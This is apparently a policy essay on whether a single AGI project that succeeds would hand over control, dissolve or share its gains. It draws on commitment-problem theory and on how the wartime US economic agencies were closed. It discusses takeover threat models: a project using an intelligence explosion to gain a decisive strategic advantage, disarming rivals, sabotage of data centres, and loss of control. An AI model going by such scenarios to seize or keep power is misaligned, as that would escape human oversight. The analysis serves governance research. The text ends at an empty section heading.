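# Handover, dissolution and benefit sharing after a single AGI project succeeds

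## What a single AGI project is, and what success would give it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it. Some writers on AI policy expect one project to get far ahead of the rest, and others want governments to make that happen. The project could belong to a state, a coalition of states or a company. If it succeeds and has AI that nobody else can match, what would oblige it to hand control to someone else, close down or share what it has gained?

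While a project is still building AGI, it needs chips, money, staff and legal permission, so the people who supply these can bargain with it. Once it succeeds, it may no longer need any of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how a US government project might guard against its own failures, advises leaders to plan for the end-state from the start, because reaching AGI first is not in itself a plan. This advice is mostly about how to use a decisive lead over foreign rivals without violence and leave other states their sovereignty. What the project would owe its own public or its partners is a separate problem.

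### The terms

Writers define AGI differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a stricter definition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A promise to hand over power "after AGI" therefore falls due on different dates under the two definitions, and as Rendall and colleagues note, a few people maintain that AGI is already here.

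Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The White House now uses "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI of every kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

An intelligence explosion would be very fast AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Better systems would develop better training methods, which would produce still better systems. The same feedback loop could extend to chip design and manufacturing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the effects to spread from technology into industry, with a rapid and sustained rise in the growth rate of physical production.

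Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A model specification is the written set of rules for how the AI should behave and whom it should obey. Anyone with the weights and the necessary skill can retrain the model to follow other rules, so the specification is binding only as long as the people who hold the weights respect it.

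A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that the first developer of superintelligence would gain this military and economic advantage, and that even a small head start in reaching superintelligence would become insurmountable. Even if the holder never used its advantage, everyone else would still depend on its restraint.

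### Three forms a single project could take

The national version has the most official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse sketches how a president might set one up using the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. By monopolising the necessary computing power, the government could in effect stop large training runs elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, particularly without Congress or the courts.

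The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks near-term superintelligence is likely to end in human extinction, analyses the same scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It lists what a US project would have to get right, including keeping ahead of other countries, avoiding war with them, turning better AI into a decisive advantage and preventing an authoritarian power grab at home. The institute considers the whole course unacceptably dangerous. The last two items are in tension, because the more completely a project turns its lead into dominance, the more power someone at home could seize.

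Several governments would jointly sponsor and oversee a coalition project. MacAskill tentatively prefers this form, and in his "Intelsat for AGI" proposal he draws on the organisation that built the first global satellite network. A company could also become the single project by getting ahead of its competitors, without any public decision.

People disagree about whether there should be a single project at all. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the benefit of less racing between Western developers against the risk of more concentrated power, and very tentatively concludes against centralising. One of its reasons bears directly on whether a project would give up power. Competing developers sell access to their best systems and watch one another for malpractice because they would otherwise lose business. A single project could adopt rules with the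 same effect, but it could reverse them more easily because its survival wouldn't depend on them.

### How a project could become a world government

The fullest statement of what success might bring comes from MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They argue that the first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. The argument runs roughly like this:

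1. Assume that the builders can make an AGI follow the rules they give it. They must then decide on the rules. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word wherever the constitution or model specification is unclear, and the power to change it.
2. The board therefore controls how the AGI behaves, and how the later systems that the AGI helps to build behave.
3. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. The project's lead over the rest of the world becomes a decisive strategic advantage, unless others check it in time.
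4. At that point the project determines what happens next for the world. It may give power back, for instance by publishing the weights or passing them to political leaders, but only if it wants to.

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that such a project might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, sabotage rival efforts to reach superintelligence, or seize the resources of space. They call this speculative and present their note as work in progress from a line of research they do not plan to pursue.

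The argument depends nearly entirely on the claim that an intelligence explosion would put the project far enough ahead to give it a decisive strategic advantage. If that claim is true, the conclusion follows almost by definition, since nobody can force the holder of such an advantage to do anything. The claim requires three conditions. Progress has to be fast, so that others have little time to react. It has to continue long enough for the resulting systems to become enormously more capable than what everyone else has. And it has to be concentrated, so that the project can keep improving its AI without relying on outsiders. A project that needs a foreign factory's chips for each new generation must keep bargaining with whoever controls the factory. MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they say only that present evidence cannot rule out the three conditions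 holding together.

A weaker point in the first two steps is that they treat "the project" as a single agent. In a company, as the two authors point out, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AGI works. Power would then go to whoever the system actually obeys, regardless of the charter.

A private company is less likely than a state or a coalition to end up governing the world, because its own government begins with far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over by force. A state has no government above it, but other countries could still obtain the weights by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmaking requires. Those threats would be weaker against a coalition, which might contain the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer powerful states outside. MacAskill and Hadshar nonetheless favour a coalition of democracies, because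 its members could resist any member that turned authoritarian. Since such a coalition would face less outside pressure, a great deal depends on whether these internal checks survive the project's success.

### The case that rivals would catch up

MacAskill and Hadshar include a less dramatic outcome among the possibilities, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to expect something similar. The paper describes AI as advancing through numbered levels of capability. Dominance might require a wide lead, such as level 30 against a rival's level 15, rather than the one-level lead that, according to the paper, advocates of racing assume will be enough at some point. Such a lead is hard to gain. If each advance needs more computing power and data than the last, followers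 need fewer resources to catch up than leaders need to move ahead, partly because followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs.

Rivals can also steal from the project or attack it, as well as imitate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A competitor who steals the weights and knows how to use them closes most of the gap at once. A state that feared subjugation could instead set the project back through sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of these points is conclusive, and better AI might improve a project's defences.

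Better AI also does not turn into power immediately. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear deterrents.

The research loop may stall for lack of computing power. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and more researchers do not produce more chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, abundant AI labour can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments better. If σ is close to zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and a laboratory with a thousand times the researchers and the same chips hardly moves faster. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ with two models in *Will Compute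 Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Labour and computing power were strong substitutes in their baseline model, but σ came out near zero when they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not settle the matter, because its model leaves out the computing bottleneck and studies only when AI labour can replace human labour.

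Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that even an intelligence explosion might not let the project rule the world. A decisive advantage requires that some person or group control the AI, and very fast development makes losing control, which is itself dangerous, more likely.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast a leading project would pull ahead. Both sides accept that others could stop it if they acted soon enough. If its lead grows over years, the project will have to deal with competitors, suppliers and governments that can make it keep its commitments, but if the lead grows within months, they may find out too late to act.

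### Four things that people run together

Proposals for what a successful project should do tend to mix four measures. Handover transfers control of the project's AI to a different, wider or more accountable authority. Dissolution ends the project as an organisation, whatever happens to its models, hardware and staff. Benefit sharing gives outsiders money, access or ownership, with or without a say in decisions. Outside checks leave the project in charge but let someone else inspect it, limit it or block particular actions.

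A national agency that held the only superintelligent model could transfer the weights and the power to amend the specification to a treaty body and stay on as that body's contractor, with no payments to anyone and no auditor over either. The legislature could instead abolish the agency and move its machines and staff into the defence ministry. The project would then have dissolved, but the same government would control the same AI. Alternatively, the agency could send every country a yearly share of the revenue without giving any of them a vote, or let a court veto dangerous uses while keeping the model, the organisation and the money.

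The proposals also separate these measures. MacAskill and Hadshar want countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, but are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Forethought's 2024 note relies on outside checks to prevent a decisive advantage from arising. It suggests external oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI, cheap public access to models close to the best, and a duty to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of the leader's best. The last measure is partly benefit sharing, since the buyers get something valuable. According to the note, such measures could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if executed well, though the leader would remain hugely powerful.

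### Where matters stand in December 2026

No single project exists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete to build the most capable models. The evidence on how fast they are progressing has changed over the past year. From August to October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending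 on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included.

This supports speed, the first of MacAskill and Hadshar's conditions, and counts somewhat against the view that scarce computing power is already holding research back. It does not show that one developer can leave the rest behind. Outsiders are also poorly placed to tell whether this is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed; the internal models rule that out. Outsiders might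 likewise see little sign of a widening lead.

Governments have so far asked for mild outside checks. On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms in part as "police yourselves". In December the companies accepted dates. Each is to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each is also to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these steps transfers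 control of a model, winds up a company or distributes any gains. Public ownership remains a demand from commentators such as Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

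## Why a promise made before success may not bind afterwards

Suppose the leaders of a national AGI project promise to pass control to an international council two years after they succeed. They may mean it, but by then perhaps nobody will be able to make them keep the promise. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if keeping it will later be against the promiser's interest.

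The project depends on its suppliers, staff and government before it succeeds, but may not need them afterwards. If it doesn't, the people it made promises to can no longer punish it for breaking them, just when control of the AI is most valuable and most tempting to keep.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these premises fit together. Let V be the value to the leaders of keeping control, H the value of what they would have left after handing over, P the punishment for refusing, and q the chance that the punishment works. Leaders who hand over get H. Leaders who refuse get V minus an expected punishment of q × P. They therefore keep the promise if

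q × P ≥ V − H

If breaking the promise is worth V = 100 to the leaders and keeping it is worth H = 40, they gain 60 by breaking it. They also risk a punishment of P = 80, with probability q. While courts, legislators and suppliers can still stop the project, q might be 0.9. The expected punishment is then 72, which exceeds the gain, so the promise holds. If q falls to 0.2 after success, the expected punishment is only 16 and the promise fails. The break-even point is q = 0.75. Success would probably raise V as well. At V = 200, the leaders would gain 160 by breaking the promise, so they would break it even if the punishment of 80 were certain.

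In Forethought's 2024 note on centralising AGI development, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would make a single project respect its checks and balances once it was hugely powerful. They had seen no plan that came close to being robust enough. In the inequality, their question is what would keep q high. A charter or an oversight board does so only if somebody can still enforce its terms or decisions against the project.

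### Why honest leaders might still break the promise

The standard treatment in economics is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In its simplest case, a government sets policy and the public makes decisions in each of two periods. People look ahead, so their first-period decisions depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government does what is best at each date, given what people have already done. By the second period the public's first-period decisions have been made, so the government chooses its policy without regard to its effect on them. But people foresaw that choice and acted on it. The consistent policy is therefore usually worse than the best plan the government could have made at the start and kept to. This holds even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what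 its actions will do.

Patents are one example. Once someone has invented a new product, the efficient policy is to refuse a patent and let everybody make it. A government known for doing this would get fewer inventions. The partners in an AGI project are in the inventor's position. They supply chips, money or political support in return for a promised share in control, and they have already supplied them by the time the promise is due.

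Threats can be as hard to believe as promises. A government may announce that it will never build flood defences for a plain, to discourage people from settling there. People build houses anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist. A legislature that threatens to cut off a disobedient AGI project could face the same difficulty. If hospitals, banks and the army depend on the project's AI by then, the project's leaders would know that carrying out the threat would hurt the legislature's own voters.

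Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers who behave like this need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted. They do what is best in their situation. Leaders with the only superintelligence might honestly judge that the council they had promised to obey was less competent or more dangerous than they were. Keeping control would then look like the responsible choice, so choosing leaders for their good intentions only partly solves the problem.

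### What a rising power cannot promise

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing to a settlement beforehand. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the settlement.

In his model, state A's chance of winning a war against state B is p₁ today and will rise to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. A can offer B everything today, but it cannot stop itself from demanding more tomorrow, when B will have to give way. B compares fighting now with one good period followed by worse terms for ever, and it attacks if

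δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is B's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one. For example, if p₁ is 0.3, δ is 0.9, and war costs B as much as everything at stake in a single period, B will tolerate a rise in A's chances to 0.34 but will attack if it expects 0.35 or more.

In this model, both states understand each other's motives and agree about who is stronger. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept from a stronger A, even though it does not expect A to invade. Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage there whatever it had promised, so the deal was not worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this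 problem alone caused the war, though he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

Outsiders to an AGI project are in B's position, so a promise can do harm before it falls due if nobody believes it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to conclude that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that change the parties' future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Control of an AGI would be an extreme example, since whoever had it would bargain from greater strength over everything else.

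### How English lenders came to trust the Crown

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways a ruler can make a promise believable. The ruler can behave well for long enough that people come to rely on it, or accept constraints that leave no room for breaking the promise. North and Weingast say that rulers have very seldom managed the first, largely because they eventually ran short of money.

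A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, and medieval kings generally did. The exceptions came when a second, usually richer, source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances. These cases closely match the claim that success removes the need for partners, because the kings repudiated their obligations when they could do without the lender.

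The early Stuart kings had little reputation to lose. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10 percent interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. Parliament had also helped to remove two kings within living memory, so the threat to remove a third was credible. Lenders responded by lending more, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697.

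Historians still argue about how much of this the Revolution caused. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports that several studies find no sharp change around 1688 in interest rates or the protection of property. Cox defends the idea of a watershed but thinks that North and Weingast missed the most important reforms. One was that Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods. William III received the customs revenue for six months, then another six, then for terms of one, four and five years. Cox estimated that the revenue Parliament could threaten to end, discounted for the time until each grant ran out, was about 7 percent of annual income for James II and 69 percent for William and Mary. New laws also forbade the Crown to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A king who meant to crush Parliament would therefore have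 had to break the law early, which would have given his opponents time to organise.

Cox's version fits an AGI project better than the simpler account in which a new constitution restrained the Crown. Written rights over taxation were old and had not restrained the Stuarts. William was restrained because he would soon need more money and could get it only from Parliament. North and Weingast add that the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. An AGI project would face neither constraint if it could earn its own income and automate its own security.

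### Why elites gave up power instead of promising money

During the nineteenth century the rich in most Western countries gave the vote to people who could be expected to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a solution to a commitment problem. In their model a rich elite rules a poor majority that can overthrow it only in some periods. When revolution threatens, the elite can offer money, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the threat passes. If the poor expect to be able to revolt only rarely, the offer is worth little to them, and the elite must extend the vote to avoid losing everything. The poor can then set taxes themselves, even in periods when they can't revolt.

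A well-organised majority that often threatens revolution is less likely to get the vote, because it can rely on the elite to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

Outsiders' leverage over an AGI project would be rare and temporary, strong while the project needs their chips and permission and weak afterwards. By the model's logic, they should use it to demand a share of control now and distrust any promise of later payments. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take back the vote once it has granted it, because people are hard to exclude after they have formed parties. A project with the only superintelligence might easily take back the share of control it had granted.

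The historical evidence for their account is suggestive. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how governments in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, but it also notes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and middle-class pressure also played a part, especially in extending the vote to women. They later corrected their formal result on when an elite will extend the vote rather than make payments, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The general mechanism is therefore a safer guide than the exact threshold in the original paper.

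### Where the argument could fail

Leaders who dislike ruling, or who care a great deal about keeping their word, may value H above V, and then no punishment is needed to make them hand over control. But outsiders cannot verify this preference in advance, and the people in charge when the project succeeds may not be the people who made the promise. A post that might bring control of the most powerful technology in the world will attract candidates who want that control.

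Success may also come gradually. The project would then deal with the same partners repeatedly, and if it broke a promise one year, it would lose their help the next. The partners can release their support in instalments, as Parliament did with William. But repeated dealing does not always make trust safe. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can safely trust the other, because whoever trusts wrongly will not be alive to retaliate. Similarly, repeated dealing protects outsiders only until the project is strong enough for one breach to be final, and if progress is gradual, they may not notice when that point arrives.

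Staff and suppliers may keep some leverage over the project. It would then lack the independence from outsiders that MacAskill and Hadshar, in their Forethought note, treat as a condition of dominance. Chipmakers would probably remain necessary for longer than engineers, because even a very capable AI needs time to build factories. Still, the project would not need full independence to resist them. In the 1630s, new customs duties almost made Charles I's government solvent and able to survive without calling Parliament. A project with enough chips in stock could similarly hold out against its suppliers while it developed a substitute.

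### The threat of sabotage

Rival states are the outsiders most likely to have force of their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states would disable any project that seemed about to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence. A rival would reason that the project endangers everyone if it loses control of its AI, and can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

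*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a rival could escalate its attacks on an AI project. The rival would begin by spying on the developers' messages and devices. It could then secretly damage training runs, openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence is difficult. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. The paper therefore predicts that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites could easily observe, would provoke attacks before it finished.

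If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, rivals have strong bargaining power before success and can use it to demand inspections or a share in control. The threat is much less useful for enforcing a promise afterwards. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, and they list a missile defence that would prevent an adversary from striking back as one possible result. A project that achieved this would have reduced q for its foreign rivals as well as for its own courts.

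The threat of attack also protects rival governments more than the project's own public. Those governments would attack to avoid being dominated, but they would have little reason to risk a war because a project had broken a promise to its own citizens. The project could also placate them by giving them access to its AI, without ever submitting to an elected body. Even a government that felt threatened may not be willing to bomb a nuclear power's data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not intend the standoff to last for decades. At best it gives governments time to agree on something more durable.

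### Three ways to make the promise hold

One remedy is to act before the project gains power, while q is still high. The project would transfer some control, or take other steps it could not easily reverse, while suppliers and courts could still refuse to cooperate. Kydland and Prescott proposed something similar for economic policy: Congress would pass rules that took effect only two years later, so that it could not adjust them to suit current conditions. The project might gain from an early transfer. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away part of its new strength if this prevents an attack. The drawback is that people must settle the arrangement before they know what the AI will be able to do.

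Another way to make a promise bind is to split the power, so that nobody can break the promise alone. After 1688 only the Crown could propose an expenditure and only Parliament could authorise it, while independent courts upheld the agreements that both had made. North and Weingast argue that Parliament did not behave as the kings had partly because the central machinery for enforcing royal demands had been dismantled in 1641, and too many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. An AGI project could divide the keys to the model, or the power to switch it off, among several holders. The division would work only as long as the holders did not collude and none could recreate the parts the others held.

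The remaining option is to change what the power-holder wants by narrowing the gap between V and H. In the earlier example, raising H from 40 to 90 would leave the leaders only 10 to gain by refusing, so even the weak expected punishment of 16 would be enough to deter them. William III had this kind of reason to accept his constraints, because Parliament's money let him fight a major war against France. An AGI project's leaders might be offered wealth, honours, legal immunity or a seat on the body that replaced them. They would also need to believe the offer, because after giving up the AI they would have little protection if a successor decided to prosecute them.

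## How the United States wound up its Second World War economic agencies

During the Second World War the US government decided which factories got steel, what shops could charge and how much sugar a family could buy. By the middle of 1947 it had given up nearly all of these powers. This is about the most encouraging precedent for the hope that a successful AGI project would give up its power. How far it applies to AGI depends on why the agencies closed.

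### What the agencies could do

The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942, decided who got scarce materials. The Second War Powers Act let the president allocate any material in short supply and make firms fill defence orders first. Roosevelt delegated both powers to the Board. It could not follow every product through every factory, so from 1943 it controlled steel, copper and aluminium, the three metals that most weapons and machines needed. Each quarter a committee estimated the supply of each metal and divided it among 13 claimants, such as the War Department and the office for civilian needs. The claimants passed their shares to contractors, who passed them on to subcontractors. The committee allotted more metal than was available because some allotments always went unused.

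In 1944 the military agencies received about 78 percent of the aluminium and 55 percent of the carbon steel, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The office for civilian needs got less than 1.5 percent of the carbon steel. The war accounted for $86 billion of the country's $199 billion output that year. The Board, which directed all this, was fairly small. Its staff peaked at 22,847 in February 1943, and it spent $86.4 million that year.

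The Office of Price Administration, which set maximum prices and rents and rationed consumer goods, needed far more people. It had 55,000 paid employees and 106,000 volunteers, most of them working on or with 5,400 local boards, according to a wartime agency statement in FRASER, the St. Louis Fed's digital archive. In a report reprinted in Utah Digital Newspapers, its administrator, Chester Bowles, put one year's budget at $185.3 million and said that price control covered nearly everything people bought. The agency never had more than about 5,000 investigators, so it depended on most people complying. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff, quoted by the Independent Institute, found signs of evasion everywhere.

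The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion had authority over both. It settled disputes between the other agencies and gave them instructions, so its staff and budget are a poor measure of its power. Congress set it up in October 1944 to succeed an earlier mobilisation office and to manage the return to a peacetime economy. There was already a dispute over who should control that return. Time's *Out from Under* describes a Senate committee's plan for an Office of Demobilization, under which the president would appoint the director but Congress would set the policies.

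The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, organised military research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that at its peak the office had 850 full-time paid employees and about 1,500 people in all. Its staff was small because universities and companies did the research. The office spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts with them, and the radar laboratory it funded at MIT alone employed over 4,000 people. Contracts often ran for only about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well. Its programmes included radar, mass-produced penicillin and, until the Army took it over in 1943, the research that led to the atomic bomb.

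### How each one ended

The Production Board began shrinking before the war was over, losing more than a quarter of its staff during 1944. President Truman abolished it effective 3 November 1945, but his order, *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*, moved all its powers, employees, records and money to a new agency under new leadership. The main change was that Truman told the new agency to use its powers to free the economy from wartime controls, and to take steps towards its own liquidation.

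Price control ended much less smoothly. The law behind it was due to expire on 30 June 1946, and Truman wanted to extend it for another year. In April the House of Representatives passed a weakened extension by 355 votes to 42. One congressman shouted that his colleagues had murdered the agency, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Price Control* (1946). Truman vetoed the final bill on 29 June. In his message, he described the choice as one between inflation with a statute and inflation without one (Truman Library, 1946). The Senate then tried to extend the old law briefly, but Time reported that this required unanimous consent and Senator O'Daniel of Texas objected.

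The law lapsed at midnight on 30 June. The agency kept its offices and employees, but Truman (1946) acknowledged in *Providing for the Interim Administration of Certain Continuing Functions* that it could no longer regulate current prices or rents without new legislation. Controls returned after 25 days, when Truman reluctantly signed a new bill. In a message also kept by the Truman Library, he called it the best bill Congress would pass. The revived agency had much less power. The Otago Daily Times' *Reduction of Powers* (1946) reports that its first act was to let fuel prices rise.

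A meat shortage brought price control to an end. Farmers had sent nearly every animal they could to slaughter while there were no price ceilings, and when ceilings returned, cattlemen kept their remaining animals off the market. Time's *Ceiling Zero* reported that Armour's main plant in Chicago, which normally processed 9,000 cattle and 26,000 hogs a week, took in 68 cattle and 139 hogs in one week. Truman lifted the meat ceilings in mid-October. On 5 November the Democrats lost both houses of Congress, and four days later he removed most of the remaining controls on prices and wages.

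In December 1946 Truman merged what was left of price control, the Production Board's successor and the reconversion office into a single Office of Temporary Controls. *Executive Order 9809* also moved some of their work to permanent departments. The Treasury took over settling war contracts, for instance, and the Federal Trade Commission took over the price office's financial reporting. The order provided for dismissing transferred staff whom the departments did not need. In April 1947 *Executive Order 9841* ordered the temporary office closed and gave rent control to an official called the Housing Expediter.

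According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush overrode opposition inside his own office and shut it down in the hope that its absence would show the need for a peacetime science agency. During the war he had told Time that he would like to see something like the office continue (*Yankee Scientist*). *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Truman, 1947) ended the office on 31 December 1947 and transferred its remaining staff, contracts and money to the military to complete the liquidation.

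### Why they closed

Expiry dates had their greatest effect on price control. The president wanted to keep the power and millions of people relied on it, but it lapsed overnight because Congress had not renewed it. If the law had continued until Congress repealed it, Truman could have vetoed the repeal, and one senator's objection would have protected the controls instead of ending them. But an expiry date only forces Congress to decide whether to renew a power. Congress first set the Second War Powers Act to expire at the end of 1944, then extended it several times. The Production Board closed because Truman abolished it while its powers were still in force.

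Money mattered most for research. The order closing Bush's office cites two budget laws as its authority, one of which took back surplus wartime appropriations. The Army and Navy had expected the office to end automatically with the war and wanted to keep the scientists. The National Academies Press' *The Postwar Organization of Science* describes how they asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body, to set up a successor, the Research Board for National Security. By early 1945 the board had members, publicity and a list of projects. Then the budget director, Harold Smith, warned Roosevelt that it would answer to no part of the government, and on 31 March Roosevelt barred the military from transferring any funds to it. The Academy's president, Frank Jewett, worried that a hastily created federal agency would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate".

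Businesses pushed hardest against price control, but they succeeded only after the fighting stopped. Meatpackers lobbied during the war without much success, according to BackStory's *Where's the Beef?* By 1946 many companies were arguing that controls held back production. The Office of Price Administration's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946* (1946) disputes this with figures from 15 industries. Hourly earnings had risen 11.4 percent from their wartime peak, and labour made up 16.1 percent of the value of the product, so a price rise of about 1.8 percent (0.114 × 0.161) would have covered the higher wages, but prices had risen 6.4 percent. The agency was defending itself, and the calculation leaves out lower productivity during the changeover to civilian goods. Still, production and profits were both at or near peacetime records, so controls were not severely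 restricting companies.

The public was less hostile to price control than Congress, at least at first. The White House claimed that telegrams ran 50 to 1 in favour of Truman's veto, though people who send telegrams are not a fair sample. By the autumn voters wanted meat, and Time's *The Politics of Meat* describes the Democrats' leader in the House demanding a 60-day suspension of the ceilings, which would have lasted past the election. The July law, which FRASER reproduces, had already set a goal of ending general price control by mid-1947 and required the president to recommend some other agency for any powers that had to continue after that. The Democrats' defeat therefore brought the end forward by at most about eight months.

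Temporary staff made the Production Board easier to close. In 1944 the number of executives on loan from companies, many of them working for a dollar a year, fell by a third, faster than the staff as a whole. Departures rose late that summer, when people thought the war was nearly won. Two of the Board's divisions closed on the recommendation of the officials who ran them. Few career civil servants would likely have done the same. But the price office also relied on temporary workers and volunteers, and its leaders fought to keep their powers. People who have somewhere else to go are less attached to an agency, but they may still want to keep it open.

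Only the end of price control tests whether outsiders can take power from a government that wants to keep it. Truman chose to abolish the Production Board, and Bush chose to close the research office. In the earlier inequality, the gain from holding on, V − H, was small for both men, so little punishment was needed to make them let go. Truman did resist the end of price control, and lost. But even then he obeyed the lapse at once, and he had no means of enforcing a price ceiling that courts would not uphold.

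### What survived the agencies

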